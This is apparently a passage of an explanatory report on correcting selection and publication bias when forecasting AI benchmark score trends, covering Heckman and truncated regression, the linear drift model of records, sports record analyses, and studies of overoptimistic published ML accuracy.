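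Suppose the true trend rises by 5 points a year and the forecaster has 100 published scores, 20 from each year. Ordinary regression will estimate about 4.4 points a year, with a standard error of 0.26. This estimate is too low because the excess in published scores shrinks as the published share grows. The two-step estimate will be right on average, but its standard error will be about 2.5, so estimates anywhere from 0 to 10 points a year would be unsurprising.

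On these assumptions, the correction has a smaller typical error than ordinary regression only with more than about 1,600 published scores on the same benchmark. The real requirement is higher, because this calculation assumes λ is known exactly. Krakauer's curves of record scores had only seven to ten points each. Maximum likelihood could do better than the two-step method because it also uses the shape of the score distribution, but this makes it more dependent on the normality assumption.

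With only two dates, the two-step method can't work without an instrument, because λ then takes just two values, which a straight line always fits perfectly. Honoré and Hu make the same point about any model whose only explanatory variable has two values. About half of the vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues took from Papers with Code had results at fewer than three dates.

### When ordinary regression does better

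Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies that had exposed this weakness and advised analysts to check for collinearity before choosing an estimator. If there was none, he preferred maximum likelihood, though the two-step method also gave reasonable results. The earlier version of his survey, *Foul or Fair?* (1997), found that ordinary regression on the observed cases was the most robust of the simple methods when collinearity was present. He grouped this method with the two-part model, which estimates the chance of observing a result and the average observed result separately, without linking their errors.

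His advice can make sense even though ordinary regression doesn't correct for selection, because an estimator's typical error depends on both its bias and its random variation. In the example with 100 published scores, ordinary regression is biased by 0.6 points a year. The correction removes that bias but adds random error about four times as large.

Other critics worried more about the method's assumptions. In a 1992 review, the sociologists Christopher Winship and Robert Mare warned that the two-step estimates may be sensitive to violations of the assumptions about how selection occurs, and they pointed readers to newer methods with weaker ones. Vella (1998), in *Estimating Models with Sample Selection Bias*, called Heckman's original model limited in structure and heavily dependent on its chosen formulas, but also described its wide use and many later extensions. Some extensions drop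 the normality assumption, and others allow selection rules more complicated than a yes-or-no decision. Methods that drop normality usually depend more on an instrument, because they cannot rely on the known bend in λ.

In criminology, *Is the Magic Still There?* concluded that the two-step method can be appropriate but is "not a magic solution". Software can prevent some common mistakes, but researchers still have to understand where the selection comes from and how large it is. For benchmark scores, this means knowing how authors, reviewers and companies decide what to publish, and forecasters mostly don't know that.

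The method's defenders reply that collinearity depends on the data set and that analysts can often address it. Leung and Yu (1996), in *Collinearity and Two-Step Estimation of Sample Selection Models*, argued that the literature contained "critical misconceptions" about the problem and proposed remedies. Toomet and Henningsen draw on their work to explain why more variation in the selection index helps. More recently, *Beyond Condition Numbers* (Honny and Chung, 2026), presented at an agricultural economics conference in July, addressed how to diagnose collinearity in Heckman models.

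Analysts commonly test for selection bias by checking whether the coefficient on λ differs from zero, and go back to ordinary regression if it doesn't. Yamagata, in *On Testing Sample Selection Bias under the Multicollinearity Problem*, found that this test has very little power under collinearity, so it usually misses real bias. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the joint model fits with and without an error correlation, remained powerful. A forecaster who got an insignificant coefficient on λ from a two-step fit would therefore learn very little about whether publication had distorted the trend.

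Maximum likelihood and the two-step method can give quite different estimates even in a large sample. Honoré and Hu compared the wages of third-generation Mexican-American women and non-Hispanic white women in four American states, using data on almost 128,000 women and no instrument. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the Mexican-American women's wages were about 7.5% lower by maximum likelihood but only 1.3% lower by the two-step method. Both methods assume normal errors, and if that assumption were right, the two estimates should have been close in a sample this large. Honoré and Hu took the difference as a reason to doubt normality for women. Their own method, which doesn't assume normality, gave a gap of about 8%, close to the maximum likelihood estimate.

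The defenders' remedies would help a benchmark forecaster only if the data included the unpublished attempts, along with either an instrument or very large changes in the published share. Without these, following Puhani's advice would mean using ordinary regression on the published scores. But collecting more papers won't fix that method's bias. In the example with a rising published share, the estimated trend would be 0.6 points a year too flat even with a million scores.

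## If only record-breaking results are published, does the trend look too steep?

The trend looks too steep while a benchmark is new, but the distortion fades. If researchers published only scores that beat every earlier one, published scores would at first rise much faster than the scores of typical attempts. Later the two would rise at the same pace, with published scores higher by a constant amount, unless the spread of scores or the yearly number of attempts kept changing. Researchers and companies don't follow this rule strictly, but it is simple enough for a forecaster to calculate its effect exactly. The AI examples below are illustrative calculations, not findings from published studies.

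### The linear drift model

In the 1980s Ballerini and Resnick introduced the linear drift model to describe sports records in populations of improving athletes. Number the attempts in the order in which they happen. Attempt n then scores

Xₙ = Yₙ + c × n

Each Yₙ is drawn independently from the same distribution. The drift c is the rise in the typical score from one attempt to the next.

If c is zero, each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so attempt n has a 1/n chance of setting a record. This holds for every continuous distribution. Records become rarer but never stop, so the record keeps rising even though nobody is getting better. Adam and Tawn (2016) likewise point out in *Modelling record times in sport with extreme value methods* that sports records have a trend even when the underlying process has none.

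With positive drift, the chance of a record falls for a while and then settles above zero, provided the distribution has a finite average. Franke, Wergen and Krug work out how quickly drift changes this chance for distributions of different shapes in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010). Only one of their cases with drift has a simple exact formula for any number of attempts, and it is also the easiest to apply to benchmarks.

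### How far records run ahead

That case is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. It approximates the best of many draws from a large family of distributions, including the normal, so it is a reasonable model of benchmark scores if each attempt is the best of many training runs or settings. In units of its scale, a measure of spread, a Gumbel draw falls below y with probability exp(−e^(−y)), and the standard deviation is about 1.28.

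The height of the record follows in four steps:

1. Attempt j is a Gumbel draw moved up by c × j. It scores below x with probability exp(−e^(−x) × e^(cj)).
2. The best of the first n attempts is below x only if all n attempts are. Multiplying their probabilities gives exp(−e^(−x) × S), where S = e^c + e^(2c) + … + e^(cn).
3. This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, moved up by ln S.
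4. S is a geometric series, equal to (e^(cn) − 1) / (1 − e^(−c)). As n grows, the −1 in the numerator stops mattering, and ln S approaches cn − ln(1 − e^(−c)).

The first term, cn, is the rise in the typical attempt. The second doesn't contain n, so in the long run selection adds a constant to published scores and leaves their slope at c.

These steps describe the standing record, which may be old, while a forecaster's data consist of new records. With Gumbel draws, the heights of standing and new records have the same distribution. Franke and colleagues note that the Gumbel is the only distribution for which the record's height is independent of whether the latest attempt set it. They also give the chance that attempt n is a record as (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−cn)). Comparing the two formulas shows that the gap between new records and typical attempts, in scale units, is minus the natural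 logarithm of this chance.

Suppose the drift is 0.05 scale units per attempt.

| Attempt | Typical attempt | Record | Gap | Chance of a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 7.7% |
| 40 | 2.00 | 4.88 | 2.88 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 3.00 | 5.97 | 2.97 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 5.00 | 8.01 | 3.01 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 6.00 | 9.02 | 3.02 | 4.9% |

The heights are the peaks of the two distributions, and the averages are 0.58 units higher in both columns. Over the first 20 attempts, the record climbs by about 0.185 units per attempt, nearly four times the drift. Between attempts 100 and 120, it climbs by 0.050 units per attempt, the same as the drift. In the long run, the gap is 3.02 units and 4.9% of attempts are published.

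The long-run slope doesn't depend on the Gumbel shape. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012) use normal draws in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* and find that the average record eventually rises as cn plus a term that grows more slowly than n.

### The first attempts on a new benchmark

Suppose that in this example one scale unit is 2 percentage points and teams make 30 attempts a year. The typical score then rises by 3 points a year, and the lasting gap is 6 points. Over the first 20 attempts, which take eight months, the record climbs about 7 points and the typical score about 2.

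Records are also most frequent in this early period. About four of the first 20 attempts set a record, counting the first, compared with about one in every 20 later. A short series of records, such as Krakauer's seven to ten points per benchmark, therefore takes much of its data from the steep early period. In this example, the expected number of records reaches seven after about 73 attempts, or nearly two and a half years, and over that time the record rises by an average of 5.5 points a year instead of 3. The expected number reaches ten after about 133 attempts, and the average rise over that time is still 4.4 points a year.

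A forecaster who wants the trend in typical attempts could drop the first year or two of records. That would remove most of the error, but it would leave only about one and a half records a year to fit the trend to.

Real benchmarks may skip part of the steep early rise because their creators usually test some existing systems before anyone else competes. If the creators had already run 20 comparable systems and published the best score, the record would rise by 0.066 units per attempt over the next 20 attempts, still about a third faster than the drift.

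### Requiring a clear improvement

Reviewers may not be impressed by a new record that beats the old one by a tenth of a point. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, study a stricter rule. A δ-record must beat every earlier attempt by more than a margin δ. For Gumbel draws, the long-run share of attempts that succeed is

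(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c) + e^(δ−c))

A fixed margin makes published scores rarer and higher but doesn't change how fast they rise in the long run. With a drift of 0.05 and a margin of one scale unit (2 points in the example), the published share falls from 4.9% to 1.9%, and the gap between published and typical scores widens from 3.02 to 3.99 units. The gap is still logarithmically related to the published share.

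Reviewers couldn't apply this exact rule because they know only the best published score. Gouet and colleagues measure the margin against every earlier attempt, including those that fell just short and stayed unpublished. If the margin is measured against the best published score instead, about 2.5% of attempts are published. In the long run, the best published score must rise at the same average rate as the drift, which is 0.05 units per attempt. Each new publication raises it by about 2 units, the margin of 1 plus an average excess of about 1, so matching the drift takes about one publication per 40 attempts.

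### When the spread of scores changes

The lasting gap is constant only if the spread of attempts is constant. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, describes a model by Krug in which the distribution keeps widening while its centre stays fixed. The widening makes very high scores more common, which has an effect similar to upward drift.

The spread of scores on an AI benchmark probably shrinks at some stage, since scores bunch together as they approach 100%. If the scale in the running example falls from 2 points to 1 over five years, the gap between records and typical attempts shrinks from 6 points to between 2 and 3, and the published line is too flat by about 0.7 points a year. A records-only rule can therefore make progress on an ageing benchmark look too slow. If the spread widened, perhaps because teams with very different budgets had joined, progress would look too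 fast.

### When the number of attempts grows

More attempts mean more chances of an exceptional score. Wergen's review credits this idea to Yang, who in 1975 modelled sports in which the number of athletes grows exponentially. Yang found that this growth alone keeps the chance of a record from falling to zero. If the number of attempts grows by 20% a year, the latest year eventually contains one sixth of all attempts so far. Even without any progress, that year would have a one-in-six chance of containing the best score.

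For Gumbel scores, a forecaster can simply add the effect of growth to the drift. Making 20% more attempts each year multiplies the sum S by an extra factor of 1.2 a year, and taking the logarithm turns this factor into a constant yearly addition. If the typical score rises by 3 points a year and the scale is 2 points, records rise by

3 + 2 × ln(1.2) = 3.36 points a year

If the number of attempts doubled every year, records would rise by about 4.4 points a year. This extra slope would last as long as the doubling continued, unlike the steep early rise on a new benchmark.

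A forecaster who used records to measure how fast typical attempts improve would overestimate the pace by 12%. The extra rise does belong in a forecast of the best published score, because the better systems exist, but that forecast also depends on how many attempts teams will make. If the number of attempts stopped growing, the yearly rise in records would fall back towards 3 points, even though no team had slowed down.

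A forecaster interested only in records can also leave typical attempts out of the model. Terpstra, in *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records*, models the chance that someone breaks the record and the amount by which they break it, both of which can change over time. This avoids guessing at unseen performances, but it doesn't show whether records fall because athletes are getting better or because more of them are competing.

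### Thinner tails weaken the effect

The size of the growth effect depends on how common exceptional scores are. In a Gumbel distribution, high scores become about 2.7 times rarer with each additional scale unit. Because this ratio is constant, every 20% increase in attempts adds the same 0.36 points.

A normal distribution has a thinner upper tail than a Gumbel distribution, so the gain from 20% more attempts is smaller and shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If scores are normal with the same standard deviation as in the example, about 2.6 points, going from 100 attempts to 120 raises the expected best score by about 0.17 points, less than half the Gumbel figure. Going from 1,000 to 1,200 raises it by 0.13 points. If scores have a hard ceiling, the gain eventually shrinks towards zero.

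Sport gives some support for thin tails. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, treat adding competitors as equivalent to compressing the time axis, because each year then contains more chances. German reunification raised the population from about 60 million to about 80 million, yet they found only a minor effect on national championship results, apart from the walking events. They had expected little change, because under their normal model the best result improves extremely slowly as the number of competitors grows. The comparison is rough, since the number of athletes at a championship doesn't necessarily grow with the population.

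Some events may also be close to a hard limit. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) cites an estimate by Einmahl and He that the men's 100-metre record is within hundredths of a second of the best possible time, while the women's record could fall by much more.

### Why Heckman's selection equation doesn't fit

Heckman's method uses separate error terms for the score and for publication, but a records-only rule has only one. A team publishes if its score at time t, a + b × t + u, is greater than the old best, R. The error u, which reflects skill and luck, affects both the score and whether it is published, so the error correlation ρ equals 1. The selection index is (a + b × t − R) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of u and R is listed on the leaderboard.

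A standard Heckman fit would misdescribe this rule. If the date were the only variable in the selection equation, the estimated chance of publication would change smoothly over time, but the true chance drops whenever somebody sets a record and recovers as typical attempts catch up. The fit would also estimate ρ from the data, although the rule fixes it at 1. The likelihood divides by √(1 − ρ²), which is zero at that value, so the numerical search could easily fail near the right answer.

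Truncated regression is a better match. This method is for data in which every case below a known cut-off is missing. Here the cut-off moves up with each record, and each published score contributes

(1/σ) × φ((score − a − b × t) / σ) / Φ((a + b × t − R) / σ)

The likelihood of each published score is its probability density divided by the chance that an attempt made on that date would beat the old record. Maximum likelihood estimation requires the published scores, their dates and the record each one had to beat, but not a list of unpublished attempts. If reviewers also require an unstated margin over the old record, the cut-off is unknown and estimation is harder.

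### A worked example

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. In the first year, the average attempt scores 76 and the existing record is 80, so an attempt has a 16% chance of beating the record. The selection index is (76 − 80)/4 = −1, which gives an inverse Mills ratio λ of 1.525. The expected score of an attempt that beats the record is therefore 76 + 4 × 1.525 = 82.1.

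In the second year the average attempt scores 79 and the score to beat is 82.1. The index is −0.775, λ is 1.348, and the expected published score is 84.4. The average rose by 3 points, but the expected published score rose by only 2.3. The score to beat rose by 2.1 points, less than the average did, so an attempt in the second year could set a record with a smaller lead over the average than in the first.

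The published trend is therefore too flat in this example. The record starts unusually far ahead of typical attempts, as it would after an exceptional result, so published scores rise too slowly until typical attempts catch up. On a new benchmark, the published trend is too steep because the record starts level with typical attempts and then moves ahead of them.

### Why record scores reveal so little

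A forecaster who knows the cut-off may still not have a precise estimate. If the average attempt in the first year had scored 70 instead of 76, the expected record would have been only 0.8 points lower, at 81.3 instead of 82.1. Records above 80 would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the forecaster would need about 20 of them to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.4. Few benchmarks have that many records, and they don't all come from the same year.

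If scores have an exponential upper tail, the margin by which a new record beats the old one contains no information about the average. Wergen's review explains that the exponential distribution has no memory, so this margin follows the same distribution however high the old record was. The Gumbel tail behaves almost the same way at high scores. A forecaster could still learn about progress from how often attempts set records, but that requires a count of the attempts that failed.

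Wergen, Hense and Krug saw a similar contrast between the number of records and their heights in temperature data, where every measurement is available for checking. At American weather stations, monthly averages from 2000 to 2010 set 1.52 times as many heat records as a stable climate would have produced. The linear drift model predicted 1.44 times as many, with an error margin of 0.13. In Europe, temperatures clearly rose between 1980 and 2010, but the heights of daily records over the whole year showed no apparent effect of the warming. The heights fitted the model in summer but not in winter, when the distribution of daily temperatures was far from normal.

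### What sports statisticians did with records

Sports statisticians, unlike benchmark forecasters, know that athletes competed every year, so a year without a record is also evidence. In econometric terms, their data are censored rather than truncated. In 1988 Richard Smith used the years without records, along with the records themselves, to estimate the underlying trend by maximum likelihood. His model treats the best performance of each year as a trend plus a random error. For a record year, the likelihood includes the probability density of the new record. For any other year, it includes only the probability that the year's best fell short of the existing record.

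In 2014, an article in the magazine Significance, *When might we see a marathon world record of less than two hours*, applied Smith's model to the men's marathon. It fitted a linear trend in speed, with Gumbel errors, to the 27 years from 1988 to 2014, ten of which had a world record. An ordinary straight line through the yearly bests ran below the world records, while the trend from Smith's model followed them closely. The article forecast that the year's best runner would break two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the world record might do so a few years earlier.

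The barrier fell at least four years before the range forecast for the yearly best, though the timing is arguably compatible with the looser remark about the record. Slides that Smith presented with Abigail Mabe in August 2026, *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* (Mabe and Smith, 2026), list a time of 1:59:30 by Sebastian Sawe at the London Marathon. The forecast had assumed that conditions would stay the same.

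Other methods do not need yearly results. Carlin and Gelfand (1993), in *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems*, consider data in which only record-breaking values are available. The likelihood must then average over all the values the missing attempts could have had. This is usually too hard to do exactly, so they approximate it by random simulation. Their method allows the average result to shift over time and attempts to depend on one another, and they demonstrate it on the Olympic high jump. Adam and Tawn later developed other ways to estimate the underlying trend from records and to check the fit, and applied them to athletics and swimming.

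Gembris and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in records was real. They calculated the average and spread of the winning performances in 22 men's events at the German championships from 1973 to 1984. They then used these to predict the best result of the next 12 years, assuming athletes made no progress. In the 100 metres, the average winning time was 10.35 seconds in both periods. The predicted best was 10.15 seconds and the actual best was 10.16, so chance alone explains why the best time was far faster than the average. In the 110-metre hurdles, the predicted best was 13.58 seconds and the actual best was 13.05, a clear sign of progress.

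Only four of the 22 events fell clearly outside the predicted range. In world competition, Gembris and colleagues found true improvement in 20% to 50% of events. But a comparison of the German averages, which used every year's winner, detected shifts in 11 of the 22 events, ten of them improvements. One or two might be false alarms, because the test used a lenient threshold. Even so, looking only at the best result seems to have missed progress that was visible in the full series. Gembris and colleagues argued similarly that using each year's best, instead of only the record-breaking years, gives better estimates of the average and spread.

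### Do records come in clusters?

All the calculations with the linear drift model assume that attempts are independent. Toxvaerd (2005), in *Record Breaking and Temporal Clustering*, questions this assumption for sport. The mile record stood for almost a decade before Roger Bannister ran the distance in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy broke Bannister's record seven weeks later. Toxvaerd argues that athletes treat the current record as the limit of what is possible and try harder once somebody has passed it. Tests on the mile, the marathon, the one-hour cycling record and the long jump all rejected the hypothesis that records are spread evenly over time, with p-values of about 4% or less.

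The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. Toxvaerd chose the length of the test window for each sport after looking at the data, which makes clusters easier to find. Records would also be unevenly spaced if attempts were independent, because records are most frequent when a competition is new. The marathon series begins in 1908, and nine of its records came in 1909. The gap of almost ten years before Bannister's run is harder to explain this way, though it followed the disruption of the Second World War.

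Dependence is at least as likely in AI, where a team that publishes a record often also publishes the method behind it, and other teams can build on that method within weeks. Typical scores on such a benchmark would jump after a breakthrough and then level off, rather than drift steadily upward. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the records could confuse the jump with the effect of selection.

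Mabe and Smith's analysis of the women's marathon shows how much the assumed shape of the trend matters, even when the data include more than record times. Their main model used the ten best women's times at each Chicago Marathon from 1998 to 2024. They estimated the probability, given earlier results, of a winning time under 2 hours 10 minutes in 2024. It was about 1% with a straight-line trend and about 25% when they let the trend bend in 2016, just before Nike introduced its Vaporfly running shoes.

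## What happened when selection models were fitted to published machine-learning scores?

Selection models have had mixed results on published machine-learning scores. A Heckman model fitted to Papers with Code data mostly gave unusable answers. A truncated regression fitted to medical studies gave plausible answers that are hard to check. Neither analysis estimated how fast scores rise over time.

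The independent researcher Gunner Levi Howe reported the Heckman fit in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, released in July 2026. The paper is mainly about whether neural networks can give accurate error margins when trained on selected data. Howe first tested the correction on artificial data with known answers, and those results help explain what went wrong when Howe later applied it to benchmark scores.

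### A test with known answers

Howe generated sets of 2,000 artificial cases. Each had an input x between −3 and 3 and an outcome that followed a wavy, rising curve, sin(1.5x) + 0.5x, plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A selection rule then hid about half of the outcomes, few at low values of x and up to about 95% at high values. The rule also depended on an instrument, a random number with no effect on the outcome, and on a second normal error. The correlation ρ between the two errors ranged from 0 to 0.9.

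Each method predicted a range meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. Howe ran every setting with eight random seeds and measured coverage, the percentage of new outcomes that fell inside the range. The results below are for ρ = 0.9, in the region where the rule left at most 30% of outcomes visible.

The uncorrected method trained five neural networks and widened its prediction range where their predictions differed, but that range covered only 64.4% of outcomes. All five networks were trained on the same unusually high outcomes, so their predictions were similar and averaged 0.44 too high, almost one standard deviation of the error. Heckman's two-step method, with a neural network in place of the straight line, covered 88.9% of outcomes and had an average error of 0.002. The uncorrected networks did fine when ρ was 0, so their problems came from the correlation rather than a shortage of data.

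Importance weighting, a common remedy, did worst, with coverage of 43.1%. It weights each visible case by one divided by its chance of being visible, so that cases that are less likely to be visible count for more. Howe used the true chances, which a real analyst would have to estimate, but the Heckman method had better coverage in all eight runs.

Importance weighting can increase the error in an average benchmark score. Suppose two groups of teams make the same number of attempts with the same average score, and ρσ is 2 points. One group publishes 50% of its attempts and the other 5%, so their published scores average 1.6 and 4.1 points too high. A plain average of all the published scores is 1.8 points too high, because most of them come from the group that publishes more. Importance weighting gives both groups equal influence, which corrects the mix of groups but not the selection within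 each group, and the error grows to 2.9 points.

Howe's artificial test favoured the Heckman method. The errors were normal, as the method assumes, the instrument was valid by design, and the data included x and the instrument even for cases with hidden outcomes. Howe also hid outcomes by a similar rule in two real data sets, on Californian house prices and wine quality, again with an instrument. In the regions with the most hidden outcomes, the two-step method gave the best-calibrated ranges of the methods a real analyst could have used, but no method reached 90% coverage there. On the wine data, even networks trained on every outcome fell short, because the errors were not normal.

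### Removing the instrument

When Howe removed the instrument from the artificial data, every method gave badly biased predictions.

| Method, with ρ = 0.9 | Coverage with an instrument | Coverage without one |
|---|---|---|
| Heckman, two-step | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, joint likelihood | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| Uncorrected networks | 64.4% | 28.8% |

The joint likelihood method's predictions were wrong by 0.58 on average, more than the standard deviation of the error, and the two-step predictions were wrong by 0.78. The data contained too little information to separate selection from the curve, so the five networks produced widely scattered results. The joint likelihood method turned this spread into wider ranges, which kept its coverage high.

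If the bias was the same throughout the region, ranges of the correct width would have covered only 68% of outcomes. Reaching 84.7% would take ranges about a third too wide. A forecaster in the same position would have a trend line in the wrong place and an error band wide enough to hide the mistake. The estimated correlation would not have revealed the problem either, because it fell to 0.14, which most analysts would take as a sign that selection hardly mattered.

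Part of the coverage was lost because removing the instrument also makes the visible outcomes more distorted before any correction. The correlated error then makes up more of the selection rule, which increases the distortion by a factor of about 1.4 for the same share of visible outcomes. This is probably why the uncorrected networks also did much worse, even though they never used the instrument. But the increase can't explain why the Heckman methods failed to remove the distortion.

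The joint likelihood method's second weakness was that it worked only when Howe held ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training rounds. Otherwise the networks fitted the curve to the selected outcomes, leaving nothing for the selection term to explain. In one trial the estimated correlation fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. A benchmark forecaster would face an extreme version of this problem if the date were the only variable in both equations and the trend could take any shape, because the trend could then absorb the whole selection term.

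### Fitting the model to Papers with Code

Howe then used the frozen copy of Papers with Code. Papers usually report a method's scores on only some of the standard datasets for a task. For each task, such as machine translation, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported scores and built a grid with a row for each method and a column for each dataset. To make the columns comparable, Howe converted each score to the number of standard deviations it was above or below the dataset's average reported score.

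The outcome equation predicted each score from the dataset and the method's ability, as measured by its other scores. The selection equation used the same variables to predict whether a paper reported the score. Because the selection equation had no instrument, the model could separate selection from ability only by assuming normal errors.

Howe made 13 fits, some to a whole grid and others to a pair of datasets. In eight of them, the estimated ρ was exactly 1 or −1, the most extreme values a correlation can have. The other five estimates included both positive and negative values, which imply opposite directions of selection. The fit for which methods tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also had scores on ImageNet-ReaL, a version with corrected labels, gave a ρ of 0.87, with a margin of 0.09. The estimate for machine translation was −0.90.

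These two estimates would lead to opposite corrections. If papers reported half of all possible scores, a ρ of 0.87 would put reported scores, on average, 0.69 standard deviations above the mean of all scores, and a ρ of −0.90 would put them 0.72 below it. The standard deviation here measures only the spread that the model leaves unexplained. Howe presents the results as a warning about the method, not as estimates of selection.

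Even precise estimates would have covered only part of what a forecaster needs to know. The grid includes a method only if at least one of its scores has been published, so the model describes which benchmarks a paper reports, not whether the paper is published. The model also contains no dates, so it cannot estimate a trend over time.

Leaving out dates may also have distorted the correlations. Suppose newer methods score higher but are not tested on an old dataset. High scores on that dataset will then be missing more often than low ones, which could produce a negative ρ even if nobody has hidden a bad result. A dataset that only recent papers use could produce a positive ρ. Howe's measure of ability would remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

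### Could a correlation of 1 be correct?

A rule that researchers publish only records can't explain all the estimates. It would make ρ equal to 1, so the eight extreme estimates might look like evidence for it, but it can't produce a negative correlation like the −0.90 for machine translation. To fit all the estimates, the rule would have to apply to some tasks and be nearly reversed in others.

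The design of the fit also counts against this reading. Howe's selection equation did not include the record that each score had to beat, so under a records-only rule, changes in the record would have become part of the unexplained error in selection and pulled ρ below 1. If the record varied as much as the scores did and independently of them, ρ would be about 0.71. A records-only rule should therefore have given moderately high positive values in this fit, not values at the limit.

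More likely, the data contained almost no information about ρ. The likelihood is then nearly flat, and small random variations in the data determine where it peaks, which is often at the limit. In the artificial data without an instrument, however, the estimate ended up near zero, possibly because training started with ρ fixed at zero and a flat likelihood would hardly have moved it.

A missing instrument doesn't always lead to an extreme estimate. To check the software, Howe fitted the same kind of model to 5,574 records of medical spending, also without an instrument. The estimated ρ was 0.74, though nobody knows the true correlation in these data either. All the results matched a textbook's to at least five decimal places, so a programming error is unlikely to have caused the extreme values.

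### Published accuracy that falls as studies grow

The truncated regression deals more directly with whether a study is published at all. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025) examined studies that use machine learning to tell people with a brain disorder from healthy people, based on brain scans, speech recordings or other data. Published accuracy tends to fall as these studies get larger, even though training on more people should make a classifier better, or at least no worse.

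In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Saidi and colleagues list 31 studies that used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. The average reported accuracy is 93.5% across the ten studies with fewer than 50 people and 83.8% across the eight with more than 200.

Saidi and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting and publication bias. Overfitting here means that researchers adjust a classifier while repeatedly checking it on the same test data, so that it partly learns the accidents of those data. Before publication, a study's accuracy is

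accuracy = A + α × n^β + ζ/√n + noise

Here n is the number of people in the study, and A is the accuracy that classifiers would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so α × n^β is a shortfall that shrinks as n grows. The term ζ/√n is the false gain from overfitting. The noise is normally distributed, and its standard deviation is also proportional to 1/√n. A team publishes only if its accuracy is above a threshold, which is lower for larger studies.

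The table below uses the values from one of their simulations, in which A is 78%. The publication thresholds, 80% for the small study and 75% for the large one, are added here for illustration.

| | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Added by overfitting | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Added by the publication threshold | 7.0 points | under 0.1 points |
| Average published accuracy | 85.0% | 78.8% |

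The larger study has the better classifier but the lower published accuracy.

### Estimating an unknown threshold

Unpublished studies leave no trace in these data, so Saidi and colleagues used a form of truncated regression. Unlike the record on a leaderboard, the publication threshold here is unknown, so the method has to estimate it too:

1. Take the lowest published accuracy as the threshold, using a sliding window that covers two neighbouring sample sizes.
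2. For trial values of A, α, β, ζ and the noise level, calculate the average and variance that published accuracies should have after everything below the threshold has been removed.
3. Search for the values that bring both as close as possible to the published data.
4. Repeat the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the studies to get an interval for each estimate.

In theory, if the errors are normal and teams publish everything above a fixed threshold and nothing below it, the average and variance of all results, including unpublished ones, can be estimated from enough published results. Halving the permitted estimation error takes roughly four times as many published results, and the number needed also rises as the published share falls.

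The theory requires a one-sided cut-off. Saidi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if the published range could have any shape, different distributions could produce the same published results. This is a problem for AI benchmarks because scores could be missing at both ends, if academics dropped weak results while companies kept their best systems private. A one-sided cut-off couldn't describe that selection.

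Saidi and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, they drew accuracies from the model itself for 100 imaginary teams at each sample size, then gave the method only those above a hidden threshold. The estimated curves were close to the true ones for all seven sets of values they tried, which shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true.

In the other, more demanding simulation, twenty simulated teams trained real classifiers on artificial data. Each team chose its input variables using all the data, including the part it later used for testing. This common mistake caused overfitting, so the simulation didn't need the model's formula to generate it. The estimated curves were again close to the true ones, but the simulation still used a sharp publication threshold.

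The real data are much thinner. The 31 Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, 20 of which occur only once, so at most sizes a single study is the only direct evidence of both the average and the spread. Saidi and colleagues also removed about the lowest tenth of accuracies as outliers to make the data fit a sharp threshold. They acknowledge that a sharp threshold may be unrealistic and leave a gradual one to future work. The results they removed are evidence that researchers sometimes publish poor accuracies.

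### Comparing the estimates with larger studies

Saidi and colleagues checked the estimates against large studies that were not in their data and should be less affected by overfitting and selection. The last column of the table is a simple average of all the published accuracies in the preprint's lists, calculated for this report as a comparison.

| Disorder, detected from brain scans | Estimated limit A (95% interval) | Large study | People or scans in large study | Simple average |
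|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 | 90% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 | 87% |

For Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, the large study's accuracy falls inside the estimated interval, but these intervals are 11 or 12 points wide. For autism, the large study's accuracy is five points below the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large autism study might have room for improvement. The correction may also have removed too little of the bias, since the autism estimate is based on only 17 studies.

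In all three cases, the simple average was at least as close to the large studies' results as the corrected estimate was, so these comparisons give no evidence that the correction predicts accuracy better. The simple average isn't necessarily the better method, because it includes many small studies in which the effects of too little training data and overfitting may happen to cancel out. The large studies are also imperfect standards, because they used particular methods and are themselves published results.

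The correction can be large. Twenty studies that used brain scans to detect ADHD report an average accuracy of 76%, but the estimated limit is 59%, with an interval from 50% to 68%. The interval stops at 50% because the search did not allow lower values.

### What could replace sample size in a benchmark trend?

The method gets much of its information from sample size. Every study reports how many people it included, and the model specifies how quickly overfitting and noise shrink as that number grows. Selection should barely affect the largest studies, so they show roughly where the true curve lies. Sample size directly affects accuracy, so it is not an instrument, but the model's formulas restrict the form that effect can take.

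Those formulas can be wrong. Saidi and colleagues note that if the data include a variable that gives away the diagnosis, the size of a study hardly matters. Results from large studies would then be too optimistic as well, and the corrected curve would be too high.

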